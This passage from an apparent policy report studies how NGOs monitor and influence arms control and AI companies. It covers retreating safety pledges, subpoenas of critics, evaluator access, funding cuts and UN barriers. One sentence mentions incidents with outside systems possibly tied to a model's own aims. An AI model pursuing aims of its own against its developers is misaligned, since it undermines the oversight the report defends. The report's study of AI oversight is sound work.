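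Critics have had much less success when a change would slow a company down. The July index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers, which one of its graders called "moving goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first in the index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the retreat suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

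Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly answered critics of this retreat in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an American advocacy group, had listed nine complaints about the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of them better. One was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the incidents with outside systems on a configuration error rather than on the model's aims, a claim the company had since walked back. But Amodei defended dropping the pause commitments, saying the company needed flexibility.

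In these cases, companies corrected a document or dropped a policy that had become embarrassing, which was easy to do. None agreed to develop AI more slowly in response to a bad grade from an NGO. The scorecards' own effect is harder to judge. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July index, but it might have improved its policies anyway to satisfy regulators or customers.

### Legal pressure on the monitors

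In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop its restructuring, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand the documents.

Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home in August. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and that became law the following month. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the names of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. He also said insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

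Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind the groups opposing it. Calvin denied that Musk was involved in Encode's work.

OpenAI had some basis for asking about money. Musk had donated to the Future of Life Institute years earlier, and a court may need to know if one party is secretly paying for supposedly independent support. But that does not explain why the company needed Calvin's messages about a state bill or a list of the journalists Johnston had talked to. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even if the company never got any documents, a group with a handful of staff had to find a lawyer, and its confidential sources had a reason to stop talking to it.

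Other monitors have faced lawsuits. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research on hate speech on the platform, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that X wanted to punish the organisation for its speech.

### What a stronger mandate would contain

A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company could not withdraw. A public authority would choose or approve the evaluator. The company could remove information only for reasons set out in the law, and those decisions could be appealed to someone outside the company. The EU already has a limited version for large online platforms, which must give approved researchers certain data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public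 data. No comparable right covers the unreleased models, training records and internal incidents that METR studies.

Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate or depend on them for money, and 春夏冬 reports that it would prefer evaluations to be paid for by a pooled or government fund. Neither fund exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluations. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this pledge is also voluntary.

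Outside testers need legal protection more than access, because they can often use a public product without permission. But the company's terms may let it close their accounts or sue them for testing its safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules for reporting flaws. Hundreds of researchers supported the proposal. Such a promise would help, but a law would be safer, because a company that dislikes the findings may deny that the research was done in good faith. Neither the promise nor the law would have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas. To prevent those, courts would have to limit what a company can demand from critics who are not part of the case.

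Mandatory incident reporting would give monitors something to check a company's account against. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protects employees who warn of serious dangers. The law helps NGOs much less, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and officials will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. An NGO that hears of an incident will not be able to tell from the summaries whether the company reported it.

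## What the cases show about when NGOs have influence

NGOs have helped win treaties that ban classes of weapons, but they have got little more from AI companies than corrected documents and some extra disclosures. The table compares the eight cases. The nuclear case has two rows because the NRDC's seismic stations and ICAN's ban treaty had little in common besides the weapon. The value column is a rough judgement of how much governments or companies would lose by giving up the technology.

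| Case | Function | Forum | Decision rule | Allied states | Visible from outside | Value of the technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Treaty negotiation | Ottawa Process | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Canada, Austria, Norway, South Africa | Injuries and mined land | Modest for most armies | Full ban in 1997, without the US, Russia or China |
| Landmine and cluster munition monitoring | Monitoring | Yearly NGO reports | None needed to publish | Donor governments | Casualties and mine types, less often who laid the mines | Modest, but higher near Russia since 2022 | Regular public record, but five states left a treaty |
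| Nuclear test monitoring | Monitoring | Agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences | Soviet consent | Soviet Union | Seismic waves | Very high | Two stations later served a US-Soviet treaty |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Treaty negotiation | UN talks | Voting, with no veto | Austria, Mexico and others | Tests and missile silos, but not what the silos hold | Very high | Ban in 2017, without any nuclear power |
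| Commercial spyware | Monitoring | Phone examinations, then courts and governments | None needed to publish | US for a time, Britain, France | Traces on phones, rarely the customer | High for police and spy agencies | Trade limits, a court order and Polish charges, but attacks continue |
| Technical standards | Standard-setting | IETF; CEN and CENELEC | Rough consensus; weighted national votes | Few | Drafts at the IETF, but not in Europe | High for companies | Some changes of wording, hard to trace in Europe |
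| Autonomous weapons | Treaty negotiation | CCW | Consensus | Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Wreckage, but not who chose the target | High and rising | Two more years of talks |
| AI treaties | Treaty negotiation | Council of Europe; UN | Closed drafting; two-thirds vote on cybercrime if consensus fails | EU on companies, US on national security | Some harm to individuals, rarely how a system works | High | Gains on secondary clauses |
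| AI companies | Monitoring | Scorecards; reviews by agreement | Company's consent for inside access | None that guarantees access | Policies and products, but not training or most incidents | Very high | Corrections and disclosures, but no slower development |

### Patterns and their exceptions

Campaigners won the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in negotiations where no state had a veto. They have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, and have not secured one. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an exception, since CCW members adopted it by consensus. A vote can also produce a treaty that the most important states ignore, as happened with nuclear weapons. The voting rule therefore strongly affects whether a treaty is adopted, but has much less effect on which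 states obey it.

The three bans also had governments that did the diplomatic work, though spyware investigators could start without such help. Having many friendly governments is not enough. Dozens of states want to negotiate on autonomous weapons, but none has led the effort as Canada did for landmines.

NGOs have usually done best when they could collect evidence without help from the party they were monitoring. METR is an exception, because it learned far more inside Anthropic than it could have from public documents. Even good evidence sometimes fails to persuade governments. Finland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty although their own armies had supplied some of the best arguments for staying.

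Governments are more willing to give up weapons that their military officers think they can do without. Yet the NRDC was able to put instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site when nuclear weapons were central to Soviet security. It did not ask the Soviet Union to give up any weapons, and Gorbachev wanted to show that he had stopped testing. How much an NGO asks a government to give up may therefore matter more than how valuable the technology is. The landmine ban is the main exception, since governments had to give up a lot to join it and most of the largest producers still signed.

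Unity among campaigners may also matter. In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, a paper published by Thailand's foreign ministry, Kamnerdrat (2026) blames the slow progress on autonomous weapons partly on divisions among campaigners. The campaign's leaders pressed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, to drop its arguments about arms races because they had less emotional appeal, and some experts felt alienated. But the landmine campaign was hardly disciplined either, since it was a loose coalition of national groups.

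These comparisons cannot show which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together, as they did for landmines.

### A survey of more than 400 NGOs

Tallberg and colleagues compared many more organisations. Between December 2011 and July 2012 they approached 900 NGOs that worked with the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. They surveyed the UN group by telephone, and 74% took part. The others received a web questionnaire, which 34% completed. They received 423 replies in total, some from business associations, which they counted as NGOs.

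Each NGO rated its own impact on policy in the body it worked with most, from 1 (none) to 10 (extremely high). About 45% of those that worked mostly with the UN chose 6 or more, compared with 25% for UNEP. The NGOs also reported how often they supplied expertise or information about people's views, how many opportunities they had to take part, how many staff they employed, and how often they used the media, campaigns or protests.

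Access had the most consistent link with influence. Compared with otherwise similar NGOs that had no opportunities to take part, those with many rated their influence about 1.6 points higher at the UN, 3.3 at UNEP and 3.6 at the three regional organisations. At the UN, NGOs that very often supplied information rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than those that supplied none. At UNEP, supplying information seemed to help mainly by getting NGOs access. At the regional organisations it made no clear difference, possibly because NGOs there work more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control closely.

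Neither staff numbers nor public campaigning consistently affected NGOs' influence. At the regional organisations, NGOs that campaigned more in public rated their influence slightly lower, perhaps because they had turned to the public after officials ignored them. A French diplomat told the researchers that a loud message is useless if negotiators cannot work it into anything.

The main weakness is that NGOs rated their own influence. The researchers checked for deliberate exaggeration and found that NGOs with fee-paying members, whom they might want to impress, did not give themselves higher scores than other NGOs did. This check would miss an error that all NGOs share. An NGO that often meets officials may feel influential because of the meetings. Officials may also be more willing to meet NGOs that already have influence.

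The result on money can be true even though NGOs struggle to pay for enough experts on Europe's standards committees. The survey compared NGOs that were already active in an international organisation, so it left out any that could not afford to be. About half of the NGOs that declined the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to answer it. The result on campaigning has a similar limit, because the survey covered routine work and provides little evidence about rare mass campaigns like the one against landmines.

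The five bodies surveyed included the Council of Europe, which later closed its AI treaty drafting to NGOs. NGOs there rated their influence about 2.7 points lower than NGOs at the African Union did, after adjusting for the other factors in the survey.

### Whether naming and shaming works

Monitoring depends on the idea that exposure changes behaviour. Political scientists have tested this mostly in human rights, where they have decades of data on many governments.

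*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) compared criticism of governments in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 with each government's conduct a year later. The criticism came from Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN's human rights commission. Violence did not fall after criticism. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a torture score 0.047 points worse on a scale from 0 to 2, and a disappearances score 0.029 points worse. These differences are small, and even criticism from all three sources was associated with a torture score only about 0.14 points worse than no criticism.

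Some governments improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, although this effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Hafner-Burton suggested that some rulers then used violence to cancel out the reforms, while others could change laws more easily than control their police.

Amnesty tends to criticise countries where abuse is already getting worse, which makes the effect of its criticism hard to isolate. In *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020) reran the analysis with more complete data, covering 2,173 country-years instead of the original 1,828. When they controlled for violence in the three previous years, as Hafner-Burton had, the harmful effect was no longer statistically significant. It reappeared only when they controlled for a single previous year, which does less to account for an existing trend.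 They also found no support for the claim that rulers offset reforms with violence. The evidence that shaming makes abuse worse is therefore weak, but their results do not show that it helps.

Amanda Murdie and David Davis found that criticism by human rights organisations did not improve governments' conduct by itself. Their study, which OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* summarises, covered about 130 states from 1992 to 2004 and used Reuters reports to identify the criticism. Conduct improved when the criticised country also had many local rights groups, or when foreign governments, international organisations or prominent individuals added pressure. Outside pressure mattered more than local groups. Similarly, in the spyware case, the most serious consequences for NSO came from the US government and WhatsApp.

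*Get the word out* (Kaire 2024) argues that most of this research misses the governments that held back because they feared exposure. In 1994, for example, the Mexican army had surrounded the Zapatista rebels, but the government chose to negotiate because of international attention. Kaire therefore measured how closely advocates and journalists monitored each country from 1976 to 2017. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, monitoring lowered the chance of new abuses by about 30% in many countries. Torture was also about 60% less common at very high levels of monitoring than at very low ones. Shaming itself had no effect, presumably because governments that committed abuses already expected criticism.

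Kaire's result is encouraging for NGOs, but a country that tolerates many monitors may also abuse people less for other reasons, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this. If Kaire is right, part of Landmine Monitor's effect is that armies laid fewer mines, which cannot be measured by counting casualties.

Other research is just as divided. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviews 23 studies, only two of them directly about mass atrocities, and reports mixed findings on whether the method works. Snyder (2019) warns that condemnation by outsiders can provoke anger and backlash. NGOs can reasonably expect publicity to help when someone with power is ready to use it, but have much less reason to expect it to work alone.

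### Neglected causes and famous successes

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, studied causes that major NGOs declined to adopt, most fully in her 2014 book *Lost Causes*. She found that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. When Human Rights Watch or the ICRC adopts a cause, smaller groups and donors tend to follow, and when they decline it, the cause usually fails, however serious the harm. In earlier work she asked why child soldiers had become a major issue while children born of wartime rape had not. Part of the answer was that neither organisations working on sexual violence nor those working on child protection treated these children as their responsibility.

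Autonomous weapons were also a neglected cause at first. ICRAC's academics called for limits in 2009, but the large disarmament NGOs did little on the subject until Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. Diplomatic talks began soon afterward.

NGOs also choose their targets unevenly. Hafner-Burton notes that eleven countries had the worst possible score for political violence in 2000, but only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among the ten countries Amnesty criticised most. The ten also included Britain and the United States. The amount of NGO attention is therefore a poor guide to where the worst harm is, though Amnesty may have had good reason to concentrate on governments that would listen.

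Neglected causes leave few records, so most research covers famous campaigns. Suppose 90 out of 100 campaigns publish casualty figures and ten of the 100 win a treaty. If the figures make no difference, about nine of the ten winners will still have published them. Someone who studies only the winners could easily conclude that publishing casualty figures helps win treaties.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, examined six arms treaties and found that weaker agreements had preceded all of them, which suggests that a modest deal can lead to a ban. This may be true, and the 1980 landmine protocol is a good example. But the paper looked only at treaties that governments adopted. To know how often a weak agreement leads to a strong one, researchers would also have to count the weak agreements that did not.

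### How often treaties lack oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, avoids part of this bias by looking at 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. It sorts the agreements by how compliance is checked. At the top level, an independent body can verify it. At the next level, states report on themselves, and below that they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements (about 50), had no oversight of any kind.

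The analysis came from a two-day research event in April 2026, so it is best read as a first count. It also includes agreements that long predate any international inspectorate, which probably raises the share of agreements without oversight. The trend since the Cold War is more informative. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, between the United States and Russia, has since expired.

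Wan and colleagues think governments accept inspection when they have a lot to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. They add that nothing slows the collapse of agreements that lack enforcement. That is true, but inspections also failed to save the last US-Russian arms control treaty.

NGOs have sometimes provided oversight where official oversight was lacking, as Landmine Monitor has. But they can do this only where they can find evidence and funding, and the BioWeapons Monitor had too little of both.

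### Which lessons carry over to AI

The past cases are a better guide to monitoring AI and banning particular uses of it than to limiting the most capable models by treaty. There are good arguments for and against using these cases as a guide, but they apply to different functions.

One objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A landmine has one use, whereas the same model can write advertisements, find flaws in software and help an army choose targets. This mainly complicates treaty negotiation, because a ban on the technology would also prohibit uses that almost everyone wants. Project Ploughshares recommends restricting particular behaviour and uses instead, as the EU has done by banning social scoring. But that approach does not satisfy people who fear the most capable models whatever their intended use. Technical standards suit a general-purpose technology better, since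 they can require testing and record-keeping for many different systems. Their drawback is vagueness, as in the European draft that lets each company choose how to measure fairness.

Another objection is that companies hold the key facts. This affects monitoring most, but it also weakens NGOs in negotiations and standards committees, where they get a hearing by providing useful information. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five international security arrangements and found that concern for business secrets had helped to block inspections for biological weapons. AI companies have the same concern, and Anthropic has already removed evidence from a METR report because of it.

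Secrecy need not rule out inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which governments created, carries out routine inspections, and a member state cannot refuse a short-notice inspection after another member accuses it of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. NGOs could campaign for a similar system for AI, but they could not carry out the inspections themselves without a legal right of entry.

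The most serious objection concerns rivalry between states and applies mainly to treaties. Unlike a mine ban, a limit on the most capable AI models would achieve little if the United States and China ignored it, because most of the leading developers are there. Each country also has reason to fear that limiting its own models would benefit the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union valued nuclear weapons very highly, but during the Cold War they still agreed to limit them and inspect each other. Wan and colleagues think there may be a similar opportunity to limit military AI before armies come to depend on it. They recommend that willing states negotiate a treaty by vote, but it would have the same weakness as the nuclear ban if the main developers stayed away.

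Campaigners for such a treaty may at least find it easier to point to victims than they did in 2012. Wan and colleagues describe a US missile strike that destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. According to a Military Times investigation cited in the paper, the likely cause was an AI targeting system's outdated data, which still listed the school as a military site. The strike is evidence for rules on how carefully people must check an AI system's suggestions. It is weaker evidence for a ban on autonomous weapons, since the system only suggested the target.

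The small number of leading AI companies makes outside scrutiny easier. A small NGO can follow all of them, whereas Landmine Monitor has to track dozens of armies and armed groups. This helps monitoring most, but it could also help treaty negotiation, because an agreement among a few governments would cover most of the leading developers. However, a small group of companies can also refuse access together, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it.

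Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land, electricity and cooling. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate their capacity. This kind of monitoring could support a treaty limiting computing power, much as seismometers supported limits on the size of nuclear tests, but it would not help with a rule about what a model may do.

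Finally, company staff can speak out, which gives monitors a source the company does not fully control. Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under the treaty. But by then the programme had been running for more than a decade.

In 2002, an opposition group similarly revealed Iran's secret nuclear work. International inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council later imposed sanctions. An employee of an AI company can warn a journalist, an NGO or, in California, a state official, but no international inspectorate could investigate the warning.

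## Whom NGOs speak for, who pays them and who can shut them out

NGOs that ask for a larger role in governing AI will face the old objection that nobody elected them. A minister who agrees to a bad treaty can lose the next election, whereas an NGO's director usually answers to a board and the organisation depends on its donors. One critic, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *NGOs* (2007), accused NGO leaders of trying to move power from sovereign states to an "unholy alliance" of NGOs and multinational companies. Bush and Hadden (2025), in *The End of the Age of NGOs?*, report that after a disaster NGOs compete to lead the response because it brings them money and media attention, sometimes at the expense of the people they are trying to help.

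NGOs usually reply that they offer evidence and arguments, not votes. In Oslo, the landmine campaign could propose a clause on survivors, but governments decided whether to adopt it, and any parliament could still refuse to ratify the treaty. This is a good answer to the charge that NGOs take power from states, but it does not address the easier access to governments that some NGOs have because they can afford to attend.

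Many NGOs also say they speak for people whom governments ignore. This claim is convincing when those people can confirm it, as landmine survivors did by speaking at conferences themselves, or when they choose the organization's leaders, as trade union members do. It is much weaker when staff in a London office state what Africans want from AI.

A third defence of NGOs is that companies lobby too, with less concern for whether they represent the public. More than half of the experts Corporate Europe Observatory counted on Europe's AI standards committee came from companies and consultancies, and the public didn't elect them either. This justifies admitting NGOs as a counterweight, but it doesn't show that NGOs represent the public.

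How much representation matters depends on the NGO's job. When Citizen Lab finds Pegasus spyware on a phone, the accuracy of the finding matters, whatever the size of Citizen Lab's membership. A mandate could even hinder a monitor. Human Rights Watch reported Ukraine's use of mines while most Western governments were supporting Ukraine, and an organisation that had to consult its supporters first might have kept quiet. Because a monitor needs accuracy and independence, its donors matter more than its membership. On a standards committee, the counterweight argument fits best, provided the NGO has the expertise. In treaty talks, an NGO can present evidence of harm without representing the victims, but if it claims to say what they want, it should be able to show how it asked them.

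### Where NGOs are based and who cannot attend

*NGO participation in global governance institutions* (Henry, Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019) traces the home countries of 7,528 NGO participants in 42 global bodies. NGOs from richer and more democratic countries took part in larger numbers and in more kinds of body. At the UN climate conferences from 2005 to 2014, the average country had 2.5 NGOs a year. The United States had about 96 more than its wealth, population and other characteristics would predict. The researchers counted branch offices by location, so Greenpeace's Russian office counted as Russian, which probably makes the field look more international than it is.

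*Patterns of Development Issues* compared the number of UN-affiliated NGOs in each region with the region's population. It found that developing regions generally had fewer than their share, and that Asia was the furthest below it.

Henry and colleagues found that NGOs from poorer countries were the least likely to spend money on forums that offer NGOs little chance of influence. If that still holds, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI will have trouble attracting them unless somebody pays their costs.

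Even a group with money for a flight may not get a visa. In July 2026 Pedro Muiambo, of the Mozambican NGO league JOINT, planned to present an independent assessment at a UN forum in New York, and a partner organisation had agreed to cover his travel. He could not go because the United States required a refundable bond of $10,000. The bond scheme became permanent in August, with bonds of up to $20,000. An alert about his case by EU SEE, a network that monitors conditions for civil society, cites official figures showing that visas issued in the covered countries fell by 83% and that almost half of roughly 20,000 applicants did not post the bond. Most of these applicants were presumably not campaigners, but the next session of the AI Dialogue is in New York, so campaigners from those countries may face the same obstacle.

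Europe is also difficult to enter. *Safeguarding Civil Society Space at the United Nations* (Scannella, 2026) lists Europe's short-stay visa as an obstacle. Citizens of 104 countries need one to visit the UN in Geneva. Africans lost $70 million on rejected European visa applications in 2024, according to Context. Moving a meeting to a poorer country does not always solve the problem. Access Now held a conference in Costa Rica after the authorities agreed to issue visas on arrival, but Rappler's *Visa justice* reports that some delegates could not get in and officials deported some of them.

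Remote participation would avoid much of this. UN human rights bodies allowed it widely during the pandemic, but Scannella writes that they have withdrawn most of it since 2023, citing the UN's shortage of money and interpreters' working conditions. In *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes*, Mosquera (2026), who runs the Ecuador-based Latin American group Diversa, asks the AI Dialogue for online channels, consultations in more languages and money for organisations with few resources. Small NGOs may need money for staff as much as for travel.

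### Dependence on donors

Governments fund much of the work that NGOs use to criticise governments. The United States had been the largest donor to human rights work for decades, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026). Such money can come with conditions. Landmine Monitor could not use its American grant to study who uses mines. More recently, Norwegian People's Aid, which also clears mines, refused State Department funding because it would have had to abandon its commitment to equality and diversity. Letman (2026), in *Trump's Anti-DEI Agenda Threatens to Slash Land Mine Disposal Efforts Globally*, warns that the same policy could disrupt clearance by other NGOs.

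Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch take no government money for their research, but private donors can attach conditions too. In 2012 Human Rights Watch accepted $470,000 from a Saudi businessman on condition that it did not spend the money on gay rights work in the Middle East and North Africa. It returned the money in 2020 and called the decision to accept it deeply regrettable. Company money creates the most obvious conflict of interest for groups that monitor companies, so many of them refuse it.

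### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration cut most US foreign aid in early 2025. Germany, Britain and France were already reducing theirs, partly to spend more on defence. Scannella cites a forecast by the Human Rights Funders Network that total annual aid would be $62 billion (28%) lower in 2026 than in 2023, and that aid for human rights would be up to $1.9 billion (31%) lower.

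Surveys suggest that other donors have replaced little of the money. In IFES's *Surveying the Global Democracy Sector* (2025), 84% of the democracy groups that responded had lost funding that year. Most had found some new support, but only 5% said it mostly made up for the loss. EU SEE's *1 in 3 civil society groups say funding cuts have threatened their survival* (2026) covered 195 organisations in 68 countries. More than half had lost at least a quarter of their budgets since early 2025, and 34% said the cuts threatened their survival. Groups that had already closed were unlikely to respond, so the true damage may be worse.

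Disarmament campaigners have had to give up some of the work that made them effective. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with fourteen of them. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion said that her organisation could not do research, travel as it wanted or bring survivors to conferences. The landmine campaign relied on all three in the 1990s. ABC News' *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (2026) reports that funding cuts have also hurt mine clearance in Southeast Asia. Landmine Monitor gets some of its casualty data from clearance organisations, so it may lose information as well as money.

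Digital rights groups depended unusually heavily on a single American programme. It had distributed more than $500 million in ten years, including $94 million in 2024, according to heise online's *US has stopped funding technology against internet blockades*. The programme then stopped issuing grants, a former official told The Guardian (*US funding for global internet freedom effectively gutted*, 2026). OONI, which has measured internet censorship since 2012 and publishes the data, got a significant part of its budget from the US government and says its work is at risk. Some African digital rights groups lost more than 60% of their staff, according to a survey cited in Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump*.

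*How Civil Society Is Fighting to Protect Digital Rights Amid Global Crisis* (Ortiz Pérez and Kay, 2025) describes the loss of local help desks in several regions. This could make spyware harder to find, since most investigations begin with a request for help. Access Now's director told Ortiz Pérez and Kay that many allies now want to focus on "national security, transnational repression, and AI innovation" instead of human rights. This change might benefit AI watchdogs but probably won't help people whose phones are infected.

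### Who pays for AI watchdogs

Groups that monitor AI companies depend less on governments and more on a few rich donors, several of whom have invested in the industry. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and funds many smaller groups. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to one gift of cryptocurrency that brought in more than $600 million, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

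Rights groups rely more on older foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur. In October 2025 these two and eight others promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people. That makes the field less dependent on donors with shares in AI companies, but it still has few funders.

Critics see a risk that the industry will gain control of the organisations that are supposed to check it. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that this directed lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors.

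In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored a California bill to hold AI developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after lawmakers had weakened it. A group captured by these companies would probably have chosen a bill they liked. But donors can influence a field without asking anyone to change a conclusion, because they decide which questions get funding. A group that studies the working conditions of people who label AI training data may never publish anything if no donor funds its work.

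The groups' main safeguard is to refuse company money, as METR does. Some have also left bodies they shared with companies. Access Now resigned in 2020 from the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded, because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' behavior. Neither step prevents conflicts of interest when individual donors own shares in those companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and if some of it goes to AI watchdogs, those groups could be evaluating the company their income depends on. Publishing donors' names would reveal the conflict but not remove it.

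### How states block NGOs at the UN

Any of the 19 states on the UN's NGO Committee can keep an NGO out of the UN without voting against it, by asking it questions. Scannella explains that each question postpones the decision until the next session, and that there is no limit on how often this can happen. In a UN transcript from May 2026, the chair is about to recommend the Canadian Bar Association when China asks about the association's participation in UN meetings in 2025. The chair forwards the question and moves to the next applicant.

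The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that helps applicants, found in *UN NGO Committee resumed session* that China, India and Pakistan asked more than half of the questions at that session. The table combines ISHR's figures with those from the civil society alliance CIVICUS and the UN Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024).

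| Session | Applications | Approved | Approved among those deferred earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | 476 | 103 (22%) | Not stated |
| January 2026 | 618 | 214 (35%) | 66 of 381 (17%) |
| May 2026 | 463 | 90 (19%) | 19 of 361 (5%) |

ISHR calls the last figure a record low, but the overall approval rate was not much lower than at the equivalent session in 2024, and about 70% of new applicants were approved in May 2026. The committee mostly delays a particular group of NGOs repeatedly. India delayed the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which opposes caste discrimination, for 15 years.

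Committee members can also act against NGOs that already have status. In January 2026, Algeria accused one group of making politically motivated statements and another of selling UN passes. Four days later, 11 members voted to recommend withdrawing the first group's status and suspending the second's for a year. Selling passes would be a serious offence, but four days was too short to find out whether it had happened.

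Governments also create and sponsor their own NGOs. Scannella reports that a growing number of these NGOs have consultative status, which lets them praise their sponsors in UN debates.

The committee's parent body, ECOSOC, can overrule it. In 2022 ECOSOC voted to admit nine blocked organisations, including the Dalit network, but ISHR noted that hundreds of others were still waiting. Contested elections to the committee could also help. In April 2026 Belarus lost the only contested race for a seat, but there were only 20 candidates for the 19 seats, and CIVICUS rates 13 of the winners as having closed or repressed civic space. The winners serve until 2030, and governments might negotiate a UN agreement on AI during that time. NGOs without status could apply separately to attend the negotiating conference, but ISHR says that at some high-level UN events any state can veto an NGO anonymously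 and without giving a reason.

### Foreign agent laws

Governments can also stop an NGO at home. Russia's 2012 law, which CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society's lifeline* describes as a blueprint, covers any organisation that receives foreign money and engages in broadly defined "political activity". Such organisations must register as foreign agents, a term that suggests spying, print the label on everything they publish, and file burdensome financial reports. Those that refuse the label must give up the money or close.

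Defenders of these laws call them transparency measures and often compare them with the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The American law generally applies only to those who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control, whereas foreign funding alone was enough to establish the foreign link under the Russian law. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia's law in June 2022, but the Council of Europe had expelled Russia three months earlier, so the ruling had little practical effect.

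Nicaragua passed a similar law in 2020, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan in 2024 and El Salvador in 2025, CIVICUS reports. Peru has instead required prior approval for foreign-funded activities since May 2025, and NGOs there may not use the money for legal action against the state, according to Sih and Abruzzini's *Foreign agents laws*. Uganda's parliament received a bill in April 2026 with sentences of up to 20 years, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Uganda to follow bad example with foreign agent law?* (2026), and has since adopted it. Bush and Hadden cite research finding that more than 130 countries have restricted international or foreign-funded NGOs in the past three decades, though many of these rules are milder than Russia's.

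Soon after Ethiopia introduced such a law in 2009, nearly all of its human rights organisations closed, and the rest gave up advocacy. Such laws also hamper international monitors, who rely on local partners to find victims and check reports. Just Security's *Distorted Laws on "Foreign Agents" Threaten Democracy* points out that in many countries those partners have few domestic donors to turn to.

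### Remedies and their results

NGOs have tried to answer their critics by publishing more about their finances and decisions, but this has not won over the public. Bush and Hadden report that in 2021, people in the 28 countries covered by the Edelman Trust Barometer said for the first time that they trusted business more than NGOs. Abuse scandals at Oxfam and other charities had damaged trust in the meantime, so the survey does not prove that openness failed. Disclosure rules are fair when they apply equally to companies and NGOs, as those of the EU's lobbying register broadly do, and attach no stigma to foreign money.

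Codes of conduct have a similar record. In 2006 eleven large INGOs, including Amnesty, Greenpeace and Oxfam, signed an accountability charter under which members reported each year on their own conduct and an independent panel reviewed the reports. In 2011 Oxfam staff in Haiti sexually exploited women, and the public learned of it only in 2018, from a newspaper. The yearly reports were unlikely to reveal misconduct that managers wanted to keep quiet.

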